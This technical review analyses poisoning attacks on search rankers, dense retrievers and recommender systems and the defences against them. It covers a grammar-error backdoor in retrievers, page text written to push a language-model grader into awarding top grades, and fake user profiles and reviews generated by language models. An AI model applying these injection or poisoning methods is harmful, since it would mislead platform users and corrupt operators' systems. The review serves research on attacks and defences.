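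Noise also increases the amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy. For a loss that counts mistakes, Haddad's bound implies an increase by a factor of 1/(2γ − 1)², which is about 1.6 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 if 40% are.

None of this guarantees robustness against an attacker. Haddad assumes the same noise rate in every query and points out that if the rate can vary freely, someone could choose the noise so that the corrupted data favour the worse of two rankers. A targeted attack does this by putting false labels on a few queries or documents.

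### Random errors on the large web-search sets

The best experiments on realistic data also use random errors. Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, compared two ways of training rankers on MSLR-WEB30K and one of the Yahoo sets. The first, a widely used method called LambdaMART, trains up to several hundred decision trees and weights each pair of documents by how much nDCG would change if they swapped places. The second uses a listwise loss, which converts the grades and the scores in a query into two sets of shares, each adding up to 1, and penalises the mismatch between them. Both rankers used the same kind of trees, so any difference came from the loss.

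Bruch gives a theoretical reason to expect the listwise loss to be more stable. The total size of its gradient with respect to the scores, summed over all the documents in a query, is at most 2. For LambdaMART, the corresponding bound is the square of the number of documents, or 14,400 for a query with 120. Bruch calls these worst-case bounds a loose measure, but they suggest that errors in long lists could change LambdaMART's scores much more than those of a model trained with the listwise loss.

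In the first test, Bruch picked documents at random in each training query and gave them new grades, which were 0 half the time and 4 5% of the time. The second test added irrelevant documents taken from other queries. Bruch repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data and measured nDCG@5 on clean test queries. In both tests and on both datasets, LambdaMART lost quality faster as the noise increased.

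A third test used false clicks. Bruch used the cascade model to simulate ten searches of a shuffled list for every training query. The simulated users initially had a 5% chance of clicking on an irrelevant document they saw, and Bruch raised this chance in steps of 5 percentage points. Over 20 repetitions, the listwise loss did better at every noise level and deteriorated more slowly as noise increased.

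These results make the listwise loss a good choice when judges are careless or clicks are accidental. They are weaker evidence that it resists bribed judges, because limiting a query's total pull does not stop one label from dominating that query. In a query with 24 worthless documents, each starts with about 4% of the target. If a judge marks one of them as perfect, its share rises to about 57%, taking the random offset in Bruch's formula at its average value.

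None of these tests used errors chosen to achieve a goal. Wang and Zuccon used deliberately reversed clicks on Microsoft's data, and the ranker got worse as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 40%. However, they tested federated training, where the false clicks do not enter a central log.

### Regularisation and what it gives up

An operator can also use stronger regularisation so that the ranker fits its data less closely. The effect is clearest for a rare query, in a ranker that starts from general features and then adjusts the result using that query's clicks.

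Suppose the general features put A ahead of B by 1 point, and training adds a penalty of (λ/2)(s − 1)² when the gap s moves away from 1. At a gap of zero, each record in favour of B pushes the gap down with a strength of one half, while the penalty pushes it up with a strength of λ. Reversing the order therefore takes more than 2λ records, which is three false records if λ is 1 and 21 if λ is 10.

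The same figures apply to honest records. If B really is the better answer, three honest users can correct a ranker with λ = 1, but twenty are not enough to correct one with λ = 10. The penalty limits the effect of surprising true records as well as false ones, so a ranker that is better protected on rare queries also learns less from the people who search for them.

Goren and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms: stronger regularisation makes a ranker vary less with its training sample but adds bias. They also found that LambdaMART's rankings were less stable than those of Ranking SVM. This matches the direction of Bruch's results, although Goren and colleagues changed the documents rather than the labels.

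Regularisation can also come with a guarantee that covers chosen corruption, at least in principle. Sotudian, Chen and Paschalidis (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Output Regression Ranking*, train a ranker for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. Closeness here means the average distance that the records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A budget ε therefore allows a small change to every record or a large change to a few. Finding the worst case directly would be hard, but they prove that the problem is equivalent to a much simpler one:

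$$\min_{B}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\theta_i-B'x_i\rVert+\varepsilon\,\lVert\tilde{B}\rVert$$

Here x is a document's feature vector, and the vector θ describes how well the document would fit each of the top positions. B is the matrix of weights the ranker learns, and B̃ is B with a fixed block of ones and zeros attached. The first term is the ordinary prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights with strength ε.

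If an attacker has moved the data by no more than ε, the expected error on the clean distribution therefore cannot exceed the value that training minimises, even if the attacker chose every change. But the guarantee limits the prediction error, not the order of the results, so a ranker with a small average error can still place one target document at the top. A larger ε covers stronger attacks, but it also shrinks the weights and makes the ranker less responsive to real differences between documents.

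The paper's experiment does not test that guarantee. Sotudian and colleagues call it "label poisoning", but they changed labels at random. They used OHSUMED, a collection of 106 queries about medical articles with grades from 0 to 2, and kept each training label with a probability of 85% in one run and 70% in another. They conclude that LambdaMART and the listwise method from Bruch's paper suffer more than theirs as the noise grows. Their own figures for nDCG@5, in percent, show no such decline:

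| Ranker | Clean labels | 15% of labels changed | 30% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ranker of Sotudian and colleagues | 47.79 | 47.76 | 48.43 |
| LambdaMART, trained for nDCG | 46.17 | 46.46 | 46.89 |
| LambdaMART, trained for average precision | 45.18 | 45.87 | 47.16 |
| Listwise loss of Bruch | 44.31 | 46.18 | 46.19 |

All four rankers scored higher with 30% of the labels changed than with clean ones. The noise probably did not improve them. On clean data, the results for the five parts of the collection had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, so differences of 1 or 2 points mean little. The experiment suggests that random relabelling at these rates does no measurable harm on OHSUMED, but it cannot show which ranker best resists such relabelling.

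### Backdoors in dense retrievers

Rankers usually order a few hundred candidates that a faster system has picked out of millions. Increasingly, that system is a dense retriever, a neural network that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It is trained on pairs of a query and a relevant passage, with a contrastive loss that pulls each pair's vectors together and pushes the query's vector away from those of other passages. If some pairs are false, the retriever can learn to associate queries with irrelevant passages.

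*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) tests an attack of this kind in which the attacker chooses the corruption. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger is a grammar error in the query, which real users make unintentionally. The corrupted retriever learns to match errors in queries with errors in passages, and the attacker adds passages with such errors to the collection. For queries without errors, the top results contained almost none of the attacker's passages, so ordinary quality checks would be unlikely to detect the attack. For queries with errors, the attack had a high success rate, although the attacker's passages made up only 0.048% of the collection.

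That percentage is a share of the collection, not of the training data. In a collection of 25 million web pages, like the one behind MQ2007, it would still come to 12,000 pages. The attacker also needs access to both the training data and the collection, so the attack combines poisoning with planting documents.

In the same paper, the attack worked better when the retriever was trained with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble a good answer but are not one. Operators often use them to teach a retriever to make finer distinctions. A likely reason is that the correct passage and the hard negatives are about the same subject, so the retriever can't use the subject to tell them apart. In a poisoned pair, it can still use the shared grammar error, and the loss rewards it for doing so.

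### When a language model assigns the grades

Human judgements are expensive, so an operator can have a language model grade the documents instead. An attacker can then try to corrupt the grades without bribing anyone, by adding text to a page that is written to influence the model, such as a statement that the page fully answers the query or an instruction to award the highest grade. If this works, the inflated grade becomes a false label in the training data, which can affect how the ranker scores pages that contain no such text.

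Haddad uses the theory of noise-tolerant losses partly to justify training on labels produced by another system. But the theory assumes that a label's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the document is relevant, not on its features. Text written to influence the judge breaks this assumption. Pages with the same wording are likely to receive the same wrong grade, so the errors are correlated and do not cancel, as in the earlier example of ten documents with the same address format.

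Checking some of the grades by hand would help more against large attacks than small ones. If people review a random 1% of the grades, the chance that they see at least one of 500 manipulated pages is over 99%. With 20 manipulated pages, which could be enough to take over a few rare queries, the chance is 18%.

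## Fake user profiles that push an item into recommendations

In a recommender built on matrix factorisation, fake users affect real ones by shifting the item vectors, which all users share. Under Bayesian Personalized Ranking, each training pair pulls the preferred item's vector towards the user's vector. A fake user is therefore most useful to the attacker if it resembles the people the attacker wants to reach. If a fake account has bought guitar strings, picks and a stand, training gives it a vector close to those of real guitarists. If the account also buys the target item, training moves the target's vector towards the whole group and raises its score for all of them.

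A one-parameter model shows that fake accounts have more effect on items with few real buyers. Let h measure how well the target item suits guitarists, and let training minimise the sum of (1 − h)² over the guitarists who bought it, plus a penalty of 10h². With n buyers, the best value is h = n/(n + 10). Five real buyers give h = 0.33, and adding ten fake ones raises it to 0.60. If the item already has 500 real buyers, adding ten fake ones raises h only from 0.980 to 0.981. An obscure item's score is therefore easier to raise, but it usually has to rise a lot before the item enters anyone's top-N list.

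### Profiles made by hand

Early attackers wrote fake profiles using simple rules. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual parts of these profiles in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*. Each profile rates the target item, normally with the top score, and adds filler items so that the account looks like a real customer's. It may also include a few items that the attacker chose for a specific purpose.

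In a random attack, the filler items and their ratings are random. An average attack gives each filler item roughly its average rating, so the profile agrees with more real users. A bandwagon attack adds bestsellers, which many real users have also bought. These profiles worked mainly on older recommenders that found the users most similar to a given user and recommended what those users liked.

Random profiles and profiles that include some popular items have very little effect on newer models. Success is usually measured by the hit rate, HR@k, which is the share of real users whose top k recommendations include a target item. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added 60 fake users to the 6,014 real ones in MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings. The recommender was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation that gives recorded user-film interactions more weight than missing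 ones. Random profiles raised HR@20 from 6.14% to 6.20%, and profiles with some popular films raised it to 6.30%. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Newer attacks search for the profiles instead of writing them by rule. Let R be the real data and F the fake profiles. The attacker solves

$$\min_{F}\;L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;\,R\cup F)$$

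The right-hand part is the operator's ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit the real and fake data together. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of F, within a limit on the number of fake users and the number of items per profile. The attack loss falls as the target items climb. Xie and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{atk}}=-\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{\hat{x}_{ut}}}{\sum_{v}e^{\hat{x}_{uv}}}$$

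where t runs over the target items, u over the real users and v over all items. The fraction is the target's share of user u's scores, after the exponential has made them all positive. Counting the target's appearances directly would not work, for the same reason that nDCG makes a poor training loss.

Choosing the set of fake profiles, F, is hard because testing a single candidate means training a whole recommender, and there are far too many candidates to test. If 60 fake users each choose 38 of MovieLens-1M's 3,232 films, the number of possible sets of profiles has more than 5,000 digits.

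The attacker usually starts by training a surrogate, a substitute for the operator's model, on whatever data they can get. They can then treat each cell of a fake profile as a number that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. Training is a long series of small steps, and the attacker can use the chain rule to calculate how a slight increase in one cell would change each step, the final parameters and the attack loss. The attacker adjusts all the cells accordingly, keeps the N highest in each profile as interactions, sets the rest to zero and starts again.

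Influence functions avoid going back through the training steps. They estimate how far the trained parameters move if the attacker adds one record z:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on that record, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which measures how strongly the existing data constrain the parameters. In the guitar example with five real buyers, the formula predicts that one fake buyer raises h by 0.044, and the true increase is 0.042. Multiplying the prediction by ten gives 0.44 for ten fake buyers, but the true increase is only 0.27. The estimate is therefore good for comparing single records but poor for predicting the effect of a large batch.

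Reinforcement learning needs no surrogate, because a program adds profiles to the real system, observes how often the target appears and shifts towards the choices that worked. Yang and colleagues mention a method that trains the language model GPT-2 to write fake reviews in this way, but object that most recommenders don't give the regular feedback it needs. Each trial also uses up fake accounts, and the attacker must wait for the operator to retrain the recommender. Yang and Gong could find a few unknown popularity counts by trial and error on live sites, but an attacker has far more to guess when building a profile of 38 items.

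### Profiles that work on an unknown model

An attack tuned on a surrogate may work less well on the real model. Xie and colleagues show this with RevAdv, an established method that uses gradients through training. With WRMF as the surrogate, RevAdv's fake profiles raised HR@10 by 32% when the victim was also WRMF. The gain was 16% against BPR (matrix factorisation with the pairwise loss above) and 22% against LightGCN, which combines each user's vector with the vectors of the items they chose and of other users who chose those items. It was 18% against SGL, a version of LightGCN with an extra training task.

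Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a step in the middle. After training the surrogate, the attacker shifts its parameters a short distance ε in the direction that hurts the attack most, then improves the fake profiles against this shifted model:

$$\min_{F}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*+\Delta),\qquad\Delta\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where g is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the parameters. Profiles that survive this should depend less on the surrogate's exact parameters. The extra cost is small, since finding Δ takes one more gradient calculation per round.

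The case for SharpAP rests on its experimental results, because the paper's proof that it limits the attack loss on the victim relies on the implausible assumption that the victim's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. Even two copies of the same model could violate this assumption, since multiplying every number in every user and item vector by −1 moves the parameters a long way without changing any scores.

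In the MovieLens-1M experiment, the attacker knew all the real interactions but not the victim model, and controlled 60 fake users with up to 38 films each. A hit means that at least one of five randomly chosen target films appeared in a real user's top 20 recommendations.

| Victim model | HR@20, no attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
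| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |

Xie and colleagues report that, compared with no attack, SharpAP raises the hit rate by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. Compared with the RevAdv attack, the gains are 30% and 5%. One would expect the larger gain on BPR if SharpAP improves transfer to other models, because WRMF was the surrogate and left little to improve.

The results for a fifth model, SimGCL, are less convincing. Its hit rate without an attack is 1.52% in one comparison and 2.42% in another on the same data, a larger difference than the 0.82 points SharpAP added.

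Xie and colleagues also ran the attack separately for popular films (the top 20%) and unpopular ones (the rest). The last two columns below are calculated from their hit rates.

| Victim and targets | No attack | With SharpAP | Relative gain | Extra users out of 6,014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, popular | 8.71% | 12.24% | 41% | 212 |
| WRMF, unpopular | 0.26% | 0.53% | 104% | 16 |
| LightGCN, popular | 8.13% | 13.26% | 63% | 309 |
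| LightGCN, unpopular | 0.46% | 0.88% | 91% | 25 |

Unpopular films gained the most in relative terms, but they reached less than a tenth as many additional people as popular films did. On the WRMF model, 60 fake accounts doubled the hit rate for five unpopular films, which meant that 16 more people were shown one of them, or about three per film.

A test on a chosen group of users shows the same problem. The attacks aimed to promote films to women but not to men, and were scored by the difference between the two groups' hit rates. For unpopular films on WRMF, Xie and colleagues report that SharpAP improved on RevAdv by 600%. In absolute terms, the difference rose from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points.

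### Promoting an item by way of another

Fake accounts making up 1% of users would number only 60 among 6,000, but many more on a large platform. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce that share to 0.1% or 0.05%. Their method uses a trigger item that the users the attacker wants to reach would accept more readily than the target item.

The attacker first trains a surrogate on part of the data, then tests each candidate trigger with a single optimisation step and chooses the item whose attack loss falls most. The fake profiles contain both the trigger and the target, so the recommender learns to associate them. The attacker then optimises the rest of each profile to promote both items, by default with equal weight. If the trigger's vector moves close to those of the chosen users, the target's vector should move close to them too.

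This resembles the fake co-visits that Yang and Gong describe, except that the two items have to become linked in a trained model instead of a table of counts.

In the main experiments, the attacker had half of each dataset and did not know the victim model. The victims were WRMF and two autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress and then reconstruct a set of interactions. The attack targeted a group of users with similar tastes. Books and Arts are Amazon datasets, and Steam covers video games.

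| Data set | Real users | Fake users | WRMF, HR@20 before and after | Mult-VAE (autoencoder), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% → 1.14% | 0% → 0.76% |
| Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% → 0.73% | 0.05% → 0.78% |
| Steam | 31,971 | 15 | 0% → 0.83% | 0% → 0.94% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% → 6.51% | 6.41% → 6.72% |

On Arts, the hit rate of WRMF rose 67-fold, but the target still reached fewer than one in 130 of its intended users. All the Books figures for this group are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that 1.14% means 12 people out of 1,050. That is more than one extra person per fake account, a good result for so few accounts. When Mao and colleagues halved the number of fake accounts to five, the Books figure for WRMF fell to 0.38%, or about four people.

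The MovieLens figures are weak evidence that the attack works. Mao and colleagues measured the unattacked recommender once for each budget, and Mult-VAE's hit rate was 6.41% in one measurement and 7.04% in the other. That difference of 0.63 percentage points is about twice the increase from the attack.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the trigger. In the main comparison on Books, a direct attack without a trigger scored zero on WRMF. But in another set of runs with the same dataset and model, and with randomly chosen users, the direct attack reached 0.31% with ten fake users, while IndirectAD reached 0.74%. The trigger therefore seems to help with ten fake users. Its benefit with five is uncertain, because the direct attack reached 0.15% and IndirectAD 0.19%, a gap smaller than IndirectAD's standard deviation.

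On Books, a trigger chosen by optimisation had more than twice the hit rate of an item that already ranked unusually high with the target group, which reached 0.53%. Searching all 20,679 books for a trigger took over three hours, but limiting the search to the 500 most popular ones cut this to about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the hit rate.

In the same test, the target book's average position in the recommendation order after the attack was about 20,340th out of 20,679. The book had reached the top 20 for a few people in the target group but was still close to last for nearly everyone else.

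### Reviews written by a language model

Some recommenders also use the text of reviews. DeepCoNN, for example, represents each user by the reviews they have written and each item by the reviews it has received. A fake user can therefore influence the model through review text as well as ratings.

Yang and colleagues' attack, RAGAN, generates both ratings and reviews. It starts from the ratings of real users who bought products similar to the target, varies them with a neural network, and gives the target five stars. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a review for each rating. Its prompt includes three real reviews that gave similar-looking products the same rating, and specifies a point of view, such as that of a buyer who cares mostly about price. Two other models steer the process. A surrogate recommender measures how well the profiles promote the target, and a detector measures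 how easily it can tell them from real ones.

Yang and colleagues tested RAGAN on three small datasets. HR@10 for DeepCoNN, whose design the attacker did not know, was zero before the attack in every case.

| Data set | Real users | Items | HR@10 with 0.5% fake users | HR@10 with 3% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Musical Instruments | 1,429 | 900 | 33.2% (7 fakes) | 56.2% (43 fakes) |
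| Amazon Automotive | 2,928 | 1,835 | 17.8% (15 fakes) | 46.2% (88 fakes) |
| Yelp | 1,599 | 1,318 | 8.4% (8 fakes) | 26.0% (48 fakes) |

These effects are much larger than those of SharpAP and IndirectAD, partly because the dataset is small. The average musical instrument has 11 reviews, and the shop has only 900 products. Forty-three fake buyers give the target almost four times the average number of reviews, all with five stars. But the size of the dataset can't fully explain the effects, since seven fake reviews are enough to put the target in a third of users' lists.

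The attacker in these runs also had all the real ratings and reviews. When the attacker had only half of them, RAGAN still reached 52.1% on the musical instruments with 43 fake users, so complete data seems to matter less than one might expect.

RAGAN also did well against three recommenders that ignore reviews, so better text does not explain all of the gain either. Against one of them, WRMF, it reached a hit rate of 63.1% on the musical instruments data, compared with 26.5% for random profiles. Yang and colleagues give no hit rate without an attack for these models. Review text can help against WRMF only indirectly, by giving the attacker's surrogate better information for choosing ratings and filler items.

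One test in the RAGAN paper suggests that copying real customers accounts for much of the attack's effect. The test configured RAGAN to make its profiles look genuine and to disregard promotion. The profiles still gave the target five stars and imitated buyers of similar products, and they reached 46.7% on WRMF. Against DeepCoNN, they reached 30.2%, a little over half the full method's result.

### Recommenders that write out the next item

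Unlike all of these models, a generative recommender gives every item a short code of several symbols. A language model reads the codes of the items in a user's history and writes the code of the next item, one symbol at a time. Large video platforms already use such systems, according to *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

One attack aims to make the target item appear in recommendations only right after a user has chosen a particular popular item, which again serves as a trigger. Each false history ends with the trigger followed by the target. The attacker has to decide which items, called the prefix, come before them.

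AlignPoison makes this choice by querying the recommender before the attack. It looks for prefixes of at most two items after which the model already ranks the trigger highly, because these are histories in which a real user might plausibly go on to choose it. It also prefers items that appear often in the model's recommendations, as a rough guide to what real users choose. A prefix Q receives the score

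$$U(Q)=\phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\cdot\text{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

where r is the trigger's rank after Q, φ is a function that gives better ranks higher values, pop is the estimated popularity of the items in Q, and the exponents set the weight of each part. The attacker then draws prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, until the budget runs out.

The attacker knew the catalogue and could submit any history and see the resulting recommendations, but had no access to the model or to real histories. The attacked model was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Industrial and Office datasets come from Amazon reviews, and MicroLens from short videos. The target items came from the least popular fifth of the items, and the trigger items from the 20 most popular. False histories made up 0.5% or 1% of the training data. If these percentages are shares of the training examples, 1% of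 Industrial is about 370 histories, divided among all the targets.

Zhang and colleagues do not give separate hit rates before and after the attack. They report the difference in percentage points, measured only on histories that end with the trigger. For the top ten recommendations, the gains were:

| Data set and share of false histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
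|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect on the Amazon data comes from placing the trigger before the target. On Office with 1% false histories, elaborate prefix selection added almost nothing. It helped more at the smaller budget, and on MicroLens it at least doubled the gain.

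Both parts of the score contributed. On Office at the smaller budget, the gain in the top three was 16.6 points with the full score, 11.2 with the trigger's rank alone and 4.8 with popularity alone. Random prefixes gave a gain of 10.0 points, so choosing popular items without checking that they lead to the trigger was worse than choosing at random.

Some of these differences may be noise. For two rival methods, every gain on Industrial is a multiple of 1/75, which suggests a test set of about 75 histories. With a set that small, four histories would change a result by more than 5 percentage points. Random prefixes with a trigger also did slightly worse on MicroLens when the attacker doubled the budget, which is hard to explain except as noise.

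The gain of 50 points can't be compared directly with SharpAP's gain of 2, because it covers only requests that come right after the trigger, while SharpAP's figure covers all users. If one request in 20 comes right after the trigger, and the attack changes nothing elsewhere, a gain of 52.4 points on those requests amounts to 2.6 points overall. That is still a lot for an item from the bottom fifth of the catalogue. A seller might also care more about the requests after the trigger than about the average, since someone who has just chosen a caliper is more likely to buy a clamp than a random visitor is.

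The assumption about queries is somewhat doubtful, because shops show recommendations for a customer's actual history and seldom let outsiders submit invented ones. An attacker might have to build each history with a real account. On MicroLens, however, 100 queries gave nearly the same result as the full search, so this obstacle may be manageable.

### From MovieLens to a large platform

None of these four papers attacked a working service. The best evidence on scale comes from Xie and colleagues, who ran the same attack with the same share of fake users on three datasets of different sizes. Gowalla records the places people visited, and Amazon-book contains book reviews. The attacked model is LightGCN, and the last column is the gain in hit rate divided by the share of fake users.

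| Data set | Real users | Items | Fake users | HR@20 before and after | Extra real users reached per fake user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,014 | 3,232 | 60 | 4.17% → 6.42% | 2.3 |
| Gowalla | 13,149 | 14,007 | 131 | 0.99% → 2.13% | 1.1 |
| Amazon-book | 52,643 | 91,599 | 526 | 0.158% → 0.188% | 0.03 |

Although the relative gain on Amazon-book was 19%, 526 fake users brought the targets to only about 16 more people. Xie and colleagues found a similar contrast when they raised the share of fake users as high as 9%. The hit rate grew faster on MovieLens than on Gowalla, and they attributed this to the larger number of items competing for the same places on Gowalla. Real catalogues are much larger than any of these. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody varied catalogue size while keeping the rest fixed.

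Attacks on large platforms may also need fewer fake accounts than a fixed percentage of all users. Mao and colleagues point out that 1% of a million users is 10,000 accounts, and 0.05% is still 500. But an attacker who wants to reach a small group with distinct tastes may need a number of accounts that depends on the group and its favourite products, not on the size of the platform. In the guitar example, only the target's buyers matter, so a million gardeners could join the shop without changing h or the ten fake guitarists' effect on it. IndirectAD's results fit this view. With ten fake users, it reached 1.14% of a group with similar tastes but only 0.40% of users chosen at random.

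An attacker is likely to have less information on a real platform. Researchers released MovieLens to the public, but a shop's clicks and purchases are mostly private, with reviews the main exception. RAGAN's partial-data tests are therefore closer to what an outsider could do than attacks that use every real interaction.

The cost of an account also depends on what the platform counts as an interaction. SharpAP's fake users on Amazon-book could have up to 57 items each. If every interaction had to be a purchase, 526 full profiles would require about 30,000 purchases to get one of five target books into the top-20 lists of 16 more people.

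## Detecting fake users and training on contaminated data

An operator who trains a recommender centrally has every user's history and can look for fakes before training. Wang and colleagues distinguish this filtering from robust training, which leaves the fakes in the data but limits what the model learns from them. Filtering works only if fake histories look different from real ones. Robust training can work without that difference, but it may also make the model learn less from real users.

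### What detectors measure

The oldest detectors turn each user's history into a few numbers. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, list the common ones in a survey that covers work up to 2025. One is the user's average correlation with the k users whose ratings are most similar. Another, called RDMA, measures how far a user departs from everyone else's opinion:

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

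Here I_u is the set of items that user u rated, r is the user's rating, r̄ is the item's average rating and n is its number of ratings. Dividing by n gives the most weight to unusual ratings of items with few ratings.

Suppose an obscure product has five honest ratings that average 2 stars. One fake 5-star rating raises the average to 2.5 and adds 2.5/6, or 0.42, to that user's sum. A 5-star rating for a bestseller with 1,000 ratings and an average of 4 adds only 0.001. But a larger attack is harder to detect. If ten fake users give the obscure product 5 stars, its average rises to 4, and each fake user's sum rises by only 0.07.

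RDMA also depends on how the fake profiles rate their filler items. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the love/hate attack, in which each profile gives the target the top rating and every filler item the lowest. These ratings differ from other users' ratings on almost every item, whereas those in an average attack differ only on the target. RDMA cannot be used on a platform that records only clicks or purchases, because there are no ratings to compare.

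A supervised detector learns from labelled examples which values indicate a fake user. Cheng and colleagues point out that data with fake users is hard to obtain from working systems. Researchers therefore simulate attacks to produce the labels, so the detector learns to recognise those attacks.

Clustering detectors group similar users and flag suspicious groups as fake, without needing labels. Some flag groups that correlate weakly with other users, as random profiles do. Others flag unusually dense clusters, because profiles generated by one program tend to resemble each other. Group-based detectors flag coordinated accounts, such as those that choose the same items or rate them in step, and can therefore catch accounts that look normal individually.

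### The base-rate problem

Detectors have to be very accurate because real users far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users, 1% of them fake, and a detector that catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 2% of the real users. The detector correctly flags 9,000 accounts and wrongly flags 19,800, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people.

When an attack uses fewer fake accounts, a larger share of the detector's alarms is false. Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of real users. At about that level, the same detector would catch 450 fakes and flag 19,990 real users, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

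Leaving a real person's history out of the training data does less harm than closing their account, but the harm is unlikely to be spread evenly. Many detectors are more likely to flag people with unusual tastes, whose histories are often the best evidence about obscure items.

### Language models that audit histories

Most detectors treat items as meaningless numbers. A language model can use the items' titles and descriptions to assess whether one person would plausibly have chosen everything in a user's history. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in two stages. First, a filter that needs little compute flags users whose histories are too similar to another user's or contain too many unpopular items. Then a language model classifies each flagged user as real or fake based on their history.

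SemanticShield detects fake users with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task. It followed an initial attempt with Llama-3-70B, a much larger general-purpose model. Training rewarded correct verdicts and penalised missing a fake user more heavily than accusing a real one.

The test covered six attacks, with nominally one fake user for every 100 real users. MIND contains news-reading data, and Clothing contains Amazon reviews. Each cell gives the share of fake users caught, then the share of real users wrongly flagged, both averaged over the six attacks.

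| Detector | MovieLens-1M | MIND | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect (unusual patterns of variation) | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
| CBS (spreads suspicion along connections) | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
| GAGE (clusters users in a graph) | 40.3% / 24.9% | 83.3% / 5.3% | 88.9% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA (coordinated groups) | 58.9% / 10.1% | 81.4% / 17.1% | 65.0% / 7.7% |
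| Llama-3-70B | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

The older detectors were also erratic. On MovieLens-1M, DGA-MFCA caught every fake user from three of the attacks but only 10% from another. PCA-VarSelect caught none of the fakes from the four attacks that use machine learning, and it wrongly flagged about 17% of real users, roughly 1,000 people. CBS did much better, but it flagged 96 real users along with 57 fake ones.

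SemanticShield's low false-alarm rate is the more important result. At the rates it achieved on MIND, the platform in the earlier example would flag 9,944 fake accounts and 2,376 real ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be fake. If only 0.05% of users were fake, however, over 80% of the flagged accounts would belong to real users.

The results may overstate how well SemanticShield detects fakes, because Li and colleagues trained it on fakes from the same six attack methods used in the tests. It also caught between 96.7% and 100% of the fakes from two methods that were not in its training data, which is encouraging, but the test sets seem to have been small. All of its detection rates are multiples of 1/60, even on MIND, where 1% of the 50,000 users would be 500, so the tests probably used about 60 fakes per attack.

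Li and colleagues also checked whether removing the flagged users hurt ordinary recommendations. They measured how often an item that a user really chose appeared in the top 50. On Clothing, the figure was 2.57% with clean data, 2.47% under attack and 2.55% after SemanticShield had removed the suspects. On MIND, it stayed between 11.50% and 11.54% in all three cases. Because the attacks changed this measure so little, it is almost no help in judging whether the defence stopped the promotion. To judge that, researchers need to measure separately how often the target items appear.

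### Trimming and reweighting

If a detector is unsure, the operator can keep a suspicious user but reduce that user's influence. Let p be the estimated probability that user u is real, and L_u the training loss on that user's records. The recommender then minimises

$$\sum_u p_u L_u$$

In the earlier guitar example, five real buyers gave the target item a score of 0.33, and ten fake users raised it to 0.60. If each fake user counts one-tenth as much as a real buyer, the score falls to 0.375. But the detector will also reduce the weight of some real buyers. If all five count 0.7 each, the score falls to 0.31, slightly below the original 0.33.

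The GraphRfi method estimates p during training. It predicts each user's behaviour and rates users who depart from the prediction as more likely to be fake. LoRec, designed for recommenders that predict the next item in a history, also uses a language model's general knowledge. Both methods rely on an attacker's behaviour differing from a real user's in ways the detector can learn.

Trimming does not need a separate detector. One method, ADT, assumes that false records are hard to fit and drops records with a high loss. This works better against accidental clicks than planned attacks. A well-made fake profile imitates real customers, so most of its records are easy to fit, and a false pattern repeated many times soon becomes easy to fit too. A real customer's first purchase in a new category may have a much higher loss and be dropped.

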